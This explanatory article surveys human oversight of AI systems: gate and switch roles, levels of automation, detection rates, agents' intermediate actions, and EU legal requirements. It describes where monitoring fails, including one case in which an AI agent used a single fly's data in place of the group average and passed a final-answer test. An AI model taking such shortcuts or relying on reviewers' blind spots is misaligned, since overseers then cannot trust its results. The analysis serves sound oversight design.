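# Types of Human-in-the-Loop Oversight and the Role of the Person Who Monitors for AI Errors

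## Background: people, machines and the word "loop"

"Human in the loop" means that a person takes some part in a process that a machine otherwise carries out. Engineers, military lawyers, machine-learning researchers and software companies all use the phrase, but they mean different things by it. In the loose sense, it covers any human involvement, from the clerk who signs off a computer's decision to the worker who labeled photographs for its training years earlier. In the strict sense, it covers only a person who must act before the process can produce an output. Much of the confusion about human oversight of AI comes from mixing up these two senses. For example, a company can truthfully say that its product has a human in the loop, meaning the loose sense, while its customers assume the strict one.

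### What a loop is

The term "loop" comes from control engineering. A thermostat measures a room's temperature (senses), compares the reading with the setting (decides) and switches the heater on or off (acts). It then measures again. This makes the process a loop, because each action affects the next reading and the thermostat can correct a mistake from the previous round. A helmsman who watches the compass and turns the wheel is literally a human in the loop.

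*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points out that most AI systems that make decisions about people have no loop of this kind. A robot receives information from its sensors and sends instructions back out to its motors. A decision system draws its information from many places and does not routinely send the outcome back to any of them. For example, an insurer's AI may decide a claim from the form, the photographs and the policy, and the insurer then sends a letter refusing payment. If the refusal was a mistake, nothing in the process detects it. The claimant may appeal, which informs the insurer slowly, or may just pay for the repair and say nothing.

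Wilson and colleagues also distinguish two meanings that the loop metaphor blurs. Keeping a friend "in the loop" means passing on information without expecting the friend to act, whereas a control loop exists to change what happens next. An employee who receives a copy of every claim decision is in the loop in the first sense but may control nothing. The paper's title, modeled on "greenwashing", names the abuse of this vagueness, in which a vendor mentions a human and lets the reader assume that the human makes the system safe. Wilson and colleagues propose asking whether the person works during training or during decisions, what effect the person has, and whether anyone has evidence of that effect.

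Those are good questions even for readers who don't mind the metaphor. The phrase is probably too common to retire, but the missing return path also matters for another reason. When results do not flow back by themselves, having a person check the insurer's decisions may be the only way to find a mistake before it does harm.

### Three traditions

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces today's use of the word "loop" to three lineages: aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning.

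The first is older and broader than its use in aviation. Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, searched old technical documents for the phrase and found its first distinct printed use in a 1958 report of the US Naval Research Laboratory, though they think engineers were already saying something like it in the 1940s. Engineers were then working on missile fire control. They treated the person tracking the target as one component of the system, but an awkward one, because people adapt, so an equation that describes an operator at one set of controls fails at the next. Birmingham and Taylor (1954) wanted the operator's task to be, mathematically, "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier". They knew that people also watched machines for safety, but they treated that as a separate matter. For them, the human in the loop was a component of the control system. McRuer and Krendel (1962),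 in *The Man-Machine System Concept*, likewise described a closed control loop with an "actively participating" operator.

Then computers took over much of the steering. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, divides the field's history from 1940 to 1985 into three fifteen-year phases. In the last phase, computers began to help operators make decisions and to carry those decisions out. Engineers called one such arrangement supervisory control, in which a computer runs the device by itself for short periods under restricted conditions while a person monitors it and occasionally takes over or reprograms it. A pilot with the autopilot on is in roughly this position. By 1983 this job was common enough in industry that Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, warned that automation meant to remove problems with the human operator may instead expand them. The approach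 she called "classic" left the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. So the side task that Birmingham and Taylor had set apart became, for many operators, most of the work. The idea of the human as a safeguard against the machine comes from this change.

In writing about weapons, the question is who authorizes force. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives the usual three categories. Robots with a human in the loop select targets and use force only on a human command. Robots with a human on the loop do both while supervised by an operator who can override them. Robots with the human out of the loop do both without human input.

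The US Department of Defense defines these categories slightly differently. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the department counts a weapon as "human in the loop" if it engages only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Certain "fire and forget" guided missiles qualify because an operator chooses their targets, even though that choice can come well before impact and nobody needs to steer the missile after launch.

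American policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a person can supply that judgment by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon, which may then operate autonomously. The report also covers a dispute partly about this boundary, in which Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Governments also disagree about the wording. At United Nations talks in Geneva in March 2026, several states pressed for binding language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

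Machine-learning researchers took up the phrase in the early 1990s, by Anderson and Fort's dating, but used it in a different sense, for people who help to train an algorithm. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024) describes the human in this tradition as typically a labeling "oracle" or a source of expert knowledge. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, use the example of active learning to show how broadly the phrase is used. In active learning, the system repeatedly selects the training examples with the most uncertain predictions for an annotator to label. *VILOD* (2025), a thesis on labeling objects in images, describes a common variant in which the model proposes the labels, people correct them, and the model is trained on the corrections. Axios (2025), in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, also counts people who do the related job of scoring chatbot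 answers for OpenAI as humans in the loop.

The machine-learning sense does involve a real loop, as Wilson and colleagues grant, because the corrections return to the model. But the person's labels improve later versions of the model, and no pending claim payment depends on them. The insurer could have humans in the loop in this sense but no oversight if it employed a hundred people to label photographs of dented cars and nobody to review the decisions.

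Many communities borrow from each other, so unsurprisingly, Anderson and Fort's table lists eleven meanings for "human in the loop" alone, including being involved in any way at all.

### Levels of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. It also proposed a scale of ten levels of automation, which made a finer vocabulary available to engineers. The scale runs from level 1, where the person does everything without help from the computer, to level 10, where the computer decides and acts, and ignores the person. According to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the scale was meant to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or it isn't.

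The middle of the scale matters most for oversight. Baum and Laux quote the later wording of two neighboring levels. At level 5 the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves", and at level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". In the insurer's office, a level 5 refusal letter waits until the reviewer approves it, and a level 6 letter goes out at five o'clock unless the reviewer stops it. At level 7 the letter goes out and the reviewer is told afterwards. If the reviewer is off sick, no letters go out at level 5 and all of them go out at level 6. Baum and Laux therefore treat the step from 5 to 6 as a change in kind, from a gate to a switch, although a numbered scale presents it as one more increment.

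Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens revised the scheme in 2000. They split the work into four functions (acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out) and allowed each function its own level. The insurer's system might gather records and estimate the damage with no human help, operate at level 5 for the decision, and pay automatically once the reviewer approves. Separate levels describe the system more accurately than a single number and expose a weakness that the single number hides, which is that the reviewer controls the decision but knows only what the automated stages have put on the screen about the claim.

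Critics complained that the original scale gave designers no guidance. Sheridan replied in his book that it was never meant to. That is fair, but it means one can know a system's exact level without knowing whether the person at level 5 reads the file.

### Counting errors

Four terms cover most of the counting needed to judge a reviewer. Suppose a machine produces 100 outputs, 10 of them wrong, and a reviewer looks at all of them. These figures are invented, with more errors than a good system would make, to keep the numbers round.

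| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | 7 (caught) | 3 (missed errors) | 10 |
| Output is correct | 9 (false alarms) | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The *error rate* is the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. The *detection rate* is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer catches, here 7 out of 10, or 70%. The other 3 are *missed errors*, wrong outputs that the reviewer lets pass. A *false alarm* is a correct output that the reviewer treats as wrong. There are 9 of these, so more than half of the reviewer's 16 flags are mistaken.

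The detection rate means little without the number of false alarms, because a reviewer who flags everything catches every error and is useless. Overall accuracy is also misleading when errors are rare, because it can favor a reviewer who flags nothing. This reviewer judged 88 outputs correctly (7 errors caught and 81 correct outputs passed), while a colleague who passed everything without looking would have judged 90 correctly and missed all 10 errors.

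The reviewer's manager sees only the bottom row of the table, 16 flagged and 84 passed. To fill in the rows above, someone has to establish which outputs were wrong, including the errors that nobody noticed at the time. An insurer that has never rechecked its passed claims does not know its reviewer's detection rate.

### Agents and their intermediate actions

The table assumes that an output is one thing, such as a score or a decision, which is not obviously true of an AI agent. An agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, pursues a goal over many steps. The model receives the goal and a set of tools, such as a database search or a payment system. It writes an action, ordinary software runs it, and the result goes back to the model, which writes the next action. This continues until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit. This is a loop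 in the engineer's full sense because the results return to the model, and it can run without a person.

Agents take many steps because users give them a goal without saying how to reach it. The agent has to look things up before it can act, and each result may change what it does next. On a single claim, the insurer's agent might open the policy, search for earlier claims, compare the photographs with repair prices, email the garage, draft a letter and order a payment. The email goes out whatever the agent decides about the claim, and if it contained the claimant's medical details, a reviewer who reads only the final letter won't find out. Mitchell and colleagues list worse cases, including deleted files and unauthorized financial transactions, and argue that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch such errors. They add that agents generate intermediate actions faster than users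 can meaningfully review them.

Agents also combine the three traditions. In Mitchell and colleagues' account, the person using an agent has to prevent unintended harm, as in aviation, and authorize consequential actions, as with weapons, while the developer may use the person's responses to train the model further. One person fills all three roles, usually while doing their own work.

Developers have started to choose which actions require human involvement. When OpenAI's agent Operator booked restaurants and bought concert tickets in a demonstration in early 2025, it handed control back to the user for passwords and payment details, Axios reported. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a study of the loops that programmers set up for agents, found human approval in 36% of the loops in a public collection, concentrated where actions were destructive, financial, external or in live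 systems. These examples are evidence of where designers put people, but they do not show how carefully those people look before they approve.

For the insurer, the simplest unit is the final decision. Suppose 2% of the AI's decisions are wrong, meaning that a careful claims adjuster with the whole file would have decided differently. The AI might have paid for damage that the policy excludes, refused a valid claim, or got the amount wrong. The insurer employs one reviewer, who works eight hours a day and sees the wrong decisions in the same format and the same fluent prose as the other 98%. The reviewer's detection rate is harder to estimate, because it depends on what the reviewer has to do and how many claims arrive in those eight hours.

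## Sorting arrangements by whether the output needs the human

The job of the insurer's reviewer depends first on whether a claim decision can go out without the reviewer. Baum and Laux classify arrangements by this kind of cause and effect, asking what would happen to the output if the person did nothing. They think the words "in" and "on" mislead people by suggesting that what matters is how close the person sits to the machine.

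### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux call a person "in the loop" of a decision process only if no run of the process can effectively produce a decision without that person's contribution. They compare the position to a gate. If the insurer's AI has written a refusal letter and saved it in a queue, the process hasn't effectively produced a decision, because nobody has been refused yet.

A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and the person can still interfere. Baum and Laux use "default" to mean what the process does when nobody outside it steps in. Every default run must produce a decision, and there must be at least one possible run in which the person prevents, changes or overrides that decision, or changes the process itself. They call this position a switch.

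The line between gate and switch falls between levels 5 and 6 of the automation scale. If the reviewer does nothing, no letter goes out at level 5, but every letter goes out at level 6. Baum and Laux's scheme also classes level 7 as a switch, even though the reviewer hears about the letter only after it has gone, because levels 6 and 7 differ only in timing.

The definitions describe a person's place in a whole process, which can differ from their part in a single decision. Suppose the reviewer at a switch stops a refusal and orders a payment instead. The payment would not have happened without the reviewer, so for this claim the reviewer was as necessary as anyone at a gate. But a person at a gate is necessary for every claim, while a person at a switch is necessary only for the claims they change. An investigator therefore can't tell from one corrected file which arrangement the insurer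 uses.

A switch can also affect more than the letter. In Baum and Laux's account, the person on the loop may change the AI system, the approver's screen, the approver, or how the organization runs the process. The insurer's team leader can move a careless reviewer to other work, which makes the role a switch over a process that contains a gate.

In the definition of a gate, "a human" should mean a role that someone has to fill, rather than a particular person. Otherwise, if ten reviewers share a queue and any of them can approve a claim, none of them would count as in the loop, because no single reviewer is necessary.

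### Testing the definitions on hard cases

A mandatory sign-off is a gate even when it has become routine. If a reviewer approves 400 letters a day without reading them, each letter still needs that approval to go out. A strength of this definition is that anyone can check from the system's design whether there is a gate. But a company that proves it has one has shown only that somebody acts on each output, not that anybody looks at it.

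A veto window is classified as a switch whether it stays open for five seconds or five days, though the difference matters a great deal to the reviewer.

Deliberate non-intervention is a harder case. At the insurer, a reviewer with a veto window might read every letter on Monday afternoon, find nothing wrong and leave them alone, then sleep through Tuesday afternoon. If the AI makes no mistakes on either day, the same letters go out and the system's records may look identical. Baum and Laux accept that the watchful reviewer made no causal difference to any of Monday's letters. They still think the watching mattered because the reviewer was ready to stop a faulty letter, and they say such readiness is a large part of good oversight. That seems right, but it leaves the insurer with the practical problem that a reviewer's attention leaves no trace until something goes wrong.

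Timeouts make arrangements harder to sort, because many systems let an approval request expire. If the insurer pays when a request expires, the arrangement is a switch, even if the screen says "awaiting approval". If the insurer refuses the claim instead, only payments need the reviewer. The claimant would surely want to know that a claim can be refused without review, and the label "human in the loop" would hide this.

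Baum and Laux acknowledge that the classification depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process. In their example, a self-driving car asks the driver to confirm each lane change, so the driver is a gate for lane changes. The car picks its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it, so the driver is a switch for routing. It also brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for any driver to correct it. The driver has no live part in that decision, but could have a part in it ahead of time if the car let them adjust the braking distance, perhaps within a range fixed by law. The claim that this car has a human in the loop is true of the lane changes, but a buyer couldn't learn from it how the braking is controlled.

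The definition of a switch is also weak because it requires only that some successful intervention be possible. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian crossing the road. An Uber employee sat at the wheel and could take over at any time, which made the employee a switch. The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software spent the next 4.1 seconds misclassifying her. It first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about as long as a person takes to react. The warning was therefore useless, and any chance the driver had of avoiding the crash depended on watching the road, but the driver was looking down.

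### Live, afterwards or in advance

Baum and Laux divide switches by when the correction happens. In synchronous correction, a person watches the system run and can step in immediately. In asynchronous correction, a person reviews daily logs or a weekly audit and changes how the system behaves from then on. In anticipatory correction, a person sets limits and permissions before the system runs.

Correction is live if the person can still act before the output takes effect, regardless of how much time has passed. If the insurer holds all its letters until the evening and somebody reviews them then, Baum and Laux class this as live correction with a delay. Their example, "decisions released only after batch review", is hard to reconcile with their own rule about sign-offs, because if the letters cannot leave until the reviewer releases them, the reviewer is a gate. The arrangement is a switch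 only if the letters would leave anyway, say at eight o'clock, when the reviewer fails to turn up.

Baum and Laux set three conditions to keep ordinary design from counting as correction in advance. Without them, every programmer might seem to be on the loop, because every design choice restricts what a system will later do. The person must be shaping a process already in service, have a particular use in mind, and be able to look at the results and revise the limits. Baum and Laux treat the last condition as the most important. An insurer meets all three if it lets its AI settle claims of up to €1,000 alone, checks the results each month and can lower the limit to €500. A vendor's choice of model architecture does not meet the last condition if nobody can revisit it once the product is in use.

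They distinguish the provider, the company that develops the system, from the deployer, the organization that uses it. The provider's product is in service from launch to retirement. During that time the insurer, as the deployer, repeatedly sets up the system, runs it and inspects the results. A monthly change to the limit happens between the insurer's runs but well within the product's working life.

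Only a person who corrects the system live can decide the outcome of the current claim, since a later reviewer sees it too late and a person who sets limits in advance doesn't yet know about it. Baum and Laux add that setting limits is a separate kind of control, because the person judges whether the range of permitted decisions is narrow enough rather than judging each decision. They suggest that for AI agents, which may act too fast and too obscurely for anyone to react, setting limits in advance may remain workable when live correction and later review don't. They have not yet published the full argument.

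They describe correction afterwards as changing the system's future behavior, but people who find a mistake afterwards can sometimes undo it too. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of banks, which stop some fraudulent payments as they happen and catch others later, in time to reverse them. Review afterwards is a reasonable safeguard for payments like these, but a poor one for an agent that has emailed a claimant's medical details to a garage. The insurer's wrongful refusals fall in between. It can pay the claimant in March what it owed in January, but the claimant may have gone without a car in the meantime.

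### Exceptions and samples

Two common arrangements, exception handling and the sample audit, do not appear by name in Baum and Laux's scheme. Exception handling as it stands fits neither the definition of a gate nor that of a switch. Suppose the insurer's AI settles 900 of 1,000 claims and passes the 100 it is least sure about to the reviewer to decide. The reviewer is not a gate for the process as a whole, because 900 decisions go out without human action. The reviewer is not a switch either, because a switch requires every default run to produce a decision, and the 100 doubtful claims would stay undecided without the reviewer.

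The solution is to split the process, as with the car. The reviewer is a gate for the 100 claims and has no role in the 900. Chiodo and colleagues use Andersen and Maalej's term "active moderation" for this design, in which people perform the tasks that the machine cannot do reliably. If the AI is confident in a wrong decision, the reviewer never sees it. Whoever chooses the confidence threshold therefore has more influence than the reviewer over which errors people can catch.

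Some filters alert a person without holding back the output. Manheim and Homewood give the example of anomaly detection, in which nobody watches continuously but the system alerts a person, who can then step in. If the flagged output takes effect unless the person acts, then the person is a switch for the flagged cases. So "we escalate the difficult cases to a human" could mean either that flagged outputs wait for a person's decision or that they take effect unless someone intervenes. To find out which, a customer has to ask what happens to a flagged case when nobody is available to review it, such as over a holiday weekend.

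A sample audit is correction afterwards if the letters have already been sent. It becomes a gate when the whole batch has to wait until someone has checked a few letters from it. All 100 letters in a batch then need that person's approval, even though the person read only 5 of them.

Manheim and Homewood offer a rough measure of any kind of supervision, which multiplies coverage, detection and remediation. To use invented percentages, if the insurer's auditor checks 5% of sent letters, recognizes 70% of the wrong ones among them and corrects 80% of those, the audit corrects 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 2.8%, of all wrong letters. That makes it of very little use for correcting errors, but an insurer runs audits mainly to learn its error rate and to change the system, and the measure leaves out both benefits.

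### Whether the person can judge without the machine

Two people in the same position may think very differently, so Baum and Laux add a second dimension, how the person arrives at a judgment. In what they call complementary intelligence, the person could in principle have reached the same judgment independently, and the machine only adds information. In hybrid intelligence, the person could not have reached the same judgment without the machine, because it shapes what they perceive or how they reason. Baum and Laux treat this distinction as a matter of degree.

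Since the two dimensions are independent, they combine into four cases:

| | Could judge independently | Judges through the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | A judge decides on parole with a computer's risk score among the evidence | A surgeon operates with computer images laid over the patient's tissue |
| Switch | An operator watches a fleet of warehouse robots on camera feeds | An intensive-care doctor supervises a warning system after long use of it |

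The doctor's case is the most troubling for oversight. The warning system monitors patients and issues alerts on its own, and the doctor can override it or escalate a case that it missed. But after long use, the doctor has come to see danger in the patterns the system was built to detect. Baum and Laux argue that this influence persists even when the doctor overrules the system. Anyone meant to notice what the system misses needs some ability to judge independently of it, and long use gradually weakens that ability.

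Their test works less well for more ordinary jobs. Suppose the insurer's reviewer has two minutes to decide each claim from a one-paragraph summary written by the AI, with the photographs and the policy one click away. The case counts as complementary because the reviewer could open them and reach an independent view. But the reviewer almost never does, and so knows only what the AI included in the summary. Predicting whether this reviewer will catch an error requires knowing what the reviewer normally looks at, while the test considers only what the reviewer could look at.

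### What other schemes bring out

Other writers sort the same arrangements by different features, and each choice exposes something that the gate and the switch leave out.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well AI agents perform ordinary research tasks. It describes three practices among people who use agents: configuring and instructing an agent before it starts (steering), following it as it works (real-time monitoring), and reconstructing what it did after it has finished (post-hoc auditing). These closely match Baum and Laux's three timings. However, Passi and Singh count mandatory approval points as monitoring, along with watching a progress display and pressing stop, so their categories don't distinguish a gate, where the agent waits for approval, from a switch, where it keeps working unless someone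 stops it.

They are much better, however, on the four things a person needs for effective oversight: knowledge of what the system can and can't do, observation of its actions, control over its behavior, and the ability to intervene in time. The ability to intervene is of little use without the other three. They argue that builders of current agents tend to provide ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, but neglect knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

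One of their cases also shows why it matters which output the person checks. The laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the final numbers fell within the accepted range and the test marked them as correct. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. A person checking only the final answer would have had good reason to approve it, but the same method could have produced a wrong result with another set of flies.

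Going back over the steps is laborious, however. Passi and Singh cite a study in which a team of five agents worked out which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and anyone going back over their steps to check the two city names would have to read a log of 7,230 words.

Manheim and Homewood are more interested in whether supervision prevents harm or deals with it later. They reserve "control" for operational measures that act before or while the system runs, such as hard-coded limits or a person who must approve. "Oversight" covers policy, governance and anything done afterward, such as reviewing decisions, hearing appeals or holding a company liable. They mainly argue that oversight does not prevent harm by itself. If an auditor or an alarm detects a pattern of wrongful refusals, that prevents the next one only if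 somebody can also change or halt the system.

They define oversight as either governance or something done after the fact, which doesn't quite fit the "active oversight" they then introduce, in which a person monitors the system in real time and steps in. They explain that this person uses oversight to trigger control. That is coherent, but it means that a reviewer who spots a bad letter and stops it moves from oversight to control within a few seconds.

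Manheim and Homewood also give an example in which the label depends on how the system is described. A person at the end of an automated production line inspects the products and rejects the bad ones. The same factory can be described as a machine overseen by a separate inspector or as one system with a human in the loop. Manheim and Homewood think management should pick a description and state it, since the choice affects how the company runs the line. The gate and the switch are slightly better labels here because they depend on whether the products pile up or ship when the inspector goes home, and that doesn't change with the description.

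But that fact can change without anyone redesigning the system. Manheim and Homewood mention a self-driving car that relies on a person inside to take over when rain blocks its sensors. If the owner starts using it to transport children, or to deliver parcels with nobody on board, there is no longer anyone who can take over, even though the software hasn't changed.

Chiodo and colleagues take the most abstract approach. They borrow from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve. It includes the "oracle machine", an imaginary computer that can query an outside source and continue with the answer. They treat the human as that source. They assume only that the developer can't program the human's answer in advance and has to work with whatever the human gives, even if it is wrong or inconsistent. They then distinguish three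 setups by how much the machine queries the human.

- **Total function.** A total function is a rule that yields an answer for every input. The machine works out the whole answer itself, and the person can only let it through or stop it. Chiodo and colleagues call this trivial monitoring.
- **Many-one reduction.** The machine works until a single question is left, puts it to the person, and gives the person's answer as its output. They call this endpoint action.
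- **Turing reduction.** The machine can ask any number of questions, choose each one in light of earlier answers, and do more work in between. They call this involved interaction.

They illustrate the three arrangements with a route planner. In trivial monitoring, it shows the driver one route to accept or reject. In endpoint action, it offers several, such as the fastest and the most fuel-efficient, and the driver picks one. In involved interaction, the driver says "I want to visit my sibling", and the planner prompts for the travel time, companions and luggage, and may suggest the train.

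Only a "real query" counts, meaning a question whose answer can change which outputs are still possible. The option to stop everything does not count. This rule excludes a system that asks its user a dozen questions, refuses to proceed until the user replies, and then ignores the answers. The user would be a gate by Baum and Laux's definition, since nothing happens without the replies, but would have contributed only permission to proceed.

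An arrangement's category in one scheme therefore doesn't determine its category in the other. If the reviewer only approves or rejects the insurer's letters before they go out, the reviewer is a gate and is doing trivial monitoring. If the reviewer also sets the amount of the payment, the reviewer is still a gate, but the output now includes the reviewer's judgment. "Trivial" is meant in the mathematical sense, and Chiodo and colleagues say that the power to stop a machine is a crucial safety role. A person whose job is to catch errors may mostly need the power to say no, though being able to correct a letter avoids having to send it back.

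Chiodo and colleagues favor involved interaction, arguing that frequent questions break one large opaque computation into several smaller ones and let in more human judgment. They acknowledge two drawbacks. It becomes hard to tell afterwards which answer caused a bad result, so responsibility becomes less clear even as the process becomes easier to explain. People also get tired, so frequent interaction can be mistaken for meaningful involvement. They also point out a limit of their theory. Mathematically, twenty yes-or-no questions carry the same information as one choice from a list of about a million options (2²⁰, or 1,048,576), but no driver could use such a list.

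Sorting five arrangements at the insurer by all four schemes gives roughly this result:

| Arrangement | Does the output need the person? | What is the person doing? | Control or oversight? | What does the machine ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter waits for a yes or no | Yes: gate | Real-time monitoring | Control | Trivial monitoring |
| Reviewer sets the amount before payment | Yes: gate | Real-time monitoring | Control | Endpoint action |
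| Letter leaves at five unless stopped | No: live switch | Real-time monitoring | Active oversight | Trivial monitoring |
| Auditor checks a sample of sent letters | No: switch, afterwards | Post-hoc auditing | Passive oversight | Nothing |
| Manager caps what the AI may pay alone | No: switch, in advance | Steering | Control | Nothing |

Every row is different, but no single column separates all five. The gate and the switch are the best starting point because they determine what happens when the person fails to act, which is the failure most relevant to oversight. But a company that describes its arrangement only in those terms leaves out what the reviewer can see and change.

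### What European law requires

Two European laws are the usual reason why companies ask these questions, and they approach the human from different sides.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" when they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as refusing them credit. A company that makes such decisions without a human must meet further conditions, such as obtaining consent and providing safeguards. Baum and Laux observe that the article is worded negatively, as a restriction on leaving humans out, and the natural way to comply is to add a human approval step. They argue that, as the article is worded, even perfunctory approval would be enough.

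Chiodo and colleagues read the same article more strictly. They cite official guidance from 2018 that the human's part must be meaningful, and they take this to require at least endpoint action, so a person who can only approve decisions is not enough. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the European Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. As Chiodo and colleagues describe the case, a person was at the end of the process, but the court treated the setup as if that person had only monitored it. Baum and Laux's criticism is therefore fair to the text of Article 22 but somewhat unfair to how regulators and judges apply it.

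The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, takes a positive approach. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The article goes on to list what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor its operation for anomalies;
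- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

This list requires far more than that "a human took part", and most of it concerns the person's knowledge and powers, much like Passi and Singh's four components. But it covers only what the system must make possible, so a provider can satisfy it with an excellent control panel even if nobody at the deployer has time to look at it.

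Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems shortly before the Act's general start date of August 2, 2026. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14.

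The delay came partly from missing technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only the quality management standard for high-risk systems and were still working on the others. Companies will have to wait to learn what "effectively" means in practice.

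The new rules apply to systems already in service only if their design changes significantly after the start date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change. A private company that puts an Annex III system into service in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design might therefore never have to comply with Article 14.

### Is oversight always a switch?

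Baum and Laux conclude from their comparison of the two laws that human oversight always implies a switch role. They define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to consciously monitor a system and intervene if necessary, in order to substantially reduce the risks the AI creates. An overseer, they say, stands outside the chain that produces decisions and can intervene without taking part in every one. It follows that a person at a gate who clicks "approve" all day is not an overseer, and that people may be better protected by a good switch role than by a bad gate.

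The last part is true, but it compares a careful person with a careless one. If both are careless, the gate has a small advantage because nothing goes out while the reviewer is on holiday. If both are careful, there is no obvious reason why the one at the gate would protect people less.

The main objection is that a careful approver also seems to oversee. A reviewer at a gate might know the AI's weak points, read each file and withhold approval when something looks wrong. This person is prepared, monitors consciously and reduces risk, and so appears to meet every element of Baum and Laux's definition. The definition does not require that the output be able to go ahead without the overseer. Baum and Laux get that requirement from a separate premise, that oversight is by its nature external to the process.

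The text of Article 14 also counts against a strict version of the claim. Its warning about automation bias specifically mentions systems that provide "recommendations for decisions to be taken by natural persons", and a person who takes the decision is usually at a gate. Its fifth paragraph goes further by barring the deployer of a remote biometric identification system from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is a gate, and the European Commission's text presents it as something that the oversight measures must ensure. The two-person rule does not apply to police, border, migration or asylum uses where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception could turn out to be wide, since police and border forces are obvious customers for such systems. Baum and Laux say they are not trying to interpret the AI Act's own terms,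 so this does not refute their taxonomy, but it does show that European lawmakers were willing to put a gate under the heading of human oversight.

Baum and Laux reply that one person can hold two distinct roles. The careful reviewer is a gate when pressing the button and an overseer when reading the file, even if both happen within the same minute. This distinction is useful because the system can require the reviewer to click but not to check the file. But the reply also weakens the original claim. When the careful reviewer finds a wrong refusal and declines to approve it, the refusal doesn't take effect because it needed approval, so there is nothing to override. If this still counts as a switch role, then "switch" no longer describes what happens to the output when the person does nothing, which is what the distinction was meant to capture.

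Whether the output needs the person depends on the process, and it seems better to treat that separately from whether the person's job is to find errors. An insurer can assign someone to look for errors whether or not the output needs that person, and can also fill either position with someone who has an entirely different purpose.

Baum and Laux's argument still holds as a warning against combining the roles. A reviewer who has to act before any letter can go out is part of the production process. If the insurer counts letters cleared per day, every careful check lowers that count, and a colleague who quickly approves everything looks like the better employee. Baum and Laux expect such a reviewer to face conflicts of interest and lose the critical distance that checking requires. They suggest adding an independent person at a higher level to review overall patterns, or building the system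 to flag disagreements between the reviewer and an independent benchmark. Either measure would help the insurer only if it had first decided that finding errors was part of the reviewer's job.

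## The monitoring role and how it differs from other human roles

The insurer's reviewer may be a gate or a switch, but whether the reviewer is supposed to look for mistakes depends on why the insurer wants a person there. Organizations are often vague about this. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain in *Humans in the Loop* that even policymakers who deliberately require a human rarely say what they want the human to do, which makes it impossible to judge whether the human does it well.

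### What the person is there for

Crootof and colleagues, who are American law professors, list nine roles that lawmakers might want a person to fill. The examples below follow theirs, but the last column is not part of their list.

| Role | Example | Does it require finding errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | A reviewer checks whether a computer's accusation of fraud is true | Yes |
| Resilience | A pilot takes over when the autopilot sends the plane into a nosedive | Only breakdowns |
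| Justificatory | An official explains to a prisoner why parole was not possible | No |
| Dignitary | A judge passes sentence so that a machine doesn't | No |
| Accountability | A doctor answers for a diagnosis that software helped to make | No, though it gives a reason to look |
| Stand-in | An agency adds a human to show that it has done something about the risks | No |
| Friction | A person approves each trade, which slows high-frequency trading | No |
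| "Warm body" | A trucker keeps a job in a truck that drives itself | No |
| Interface | A tax adviser enters a client's details into specialized software | No |

Only the corrective role is about errors in the machine's everyday output. The resilience role is close, but a pilot can notice a nosedive without studying every small adjustment by the autopilot, and must then still be able to fly the plane. A person can fully perform any of the other seven roles in the table without catching a mistake.

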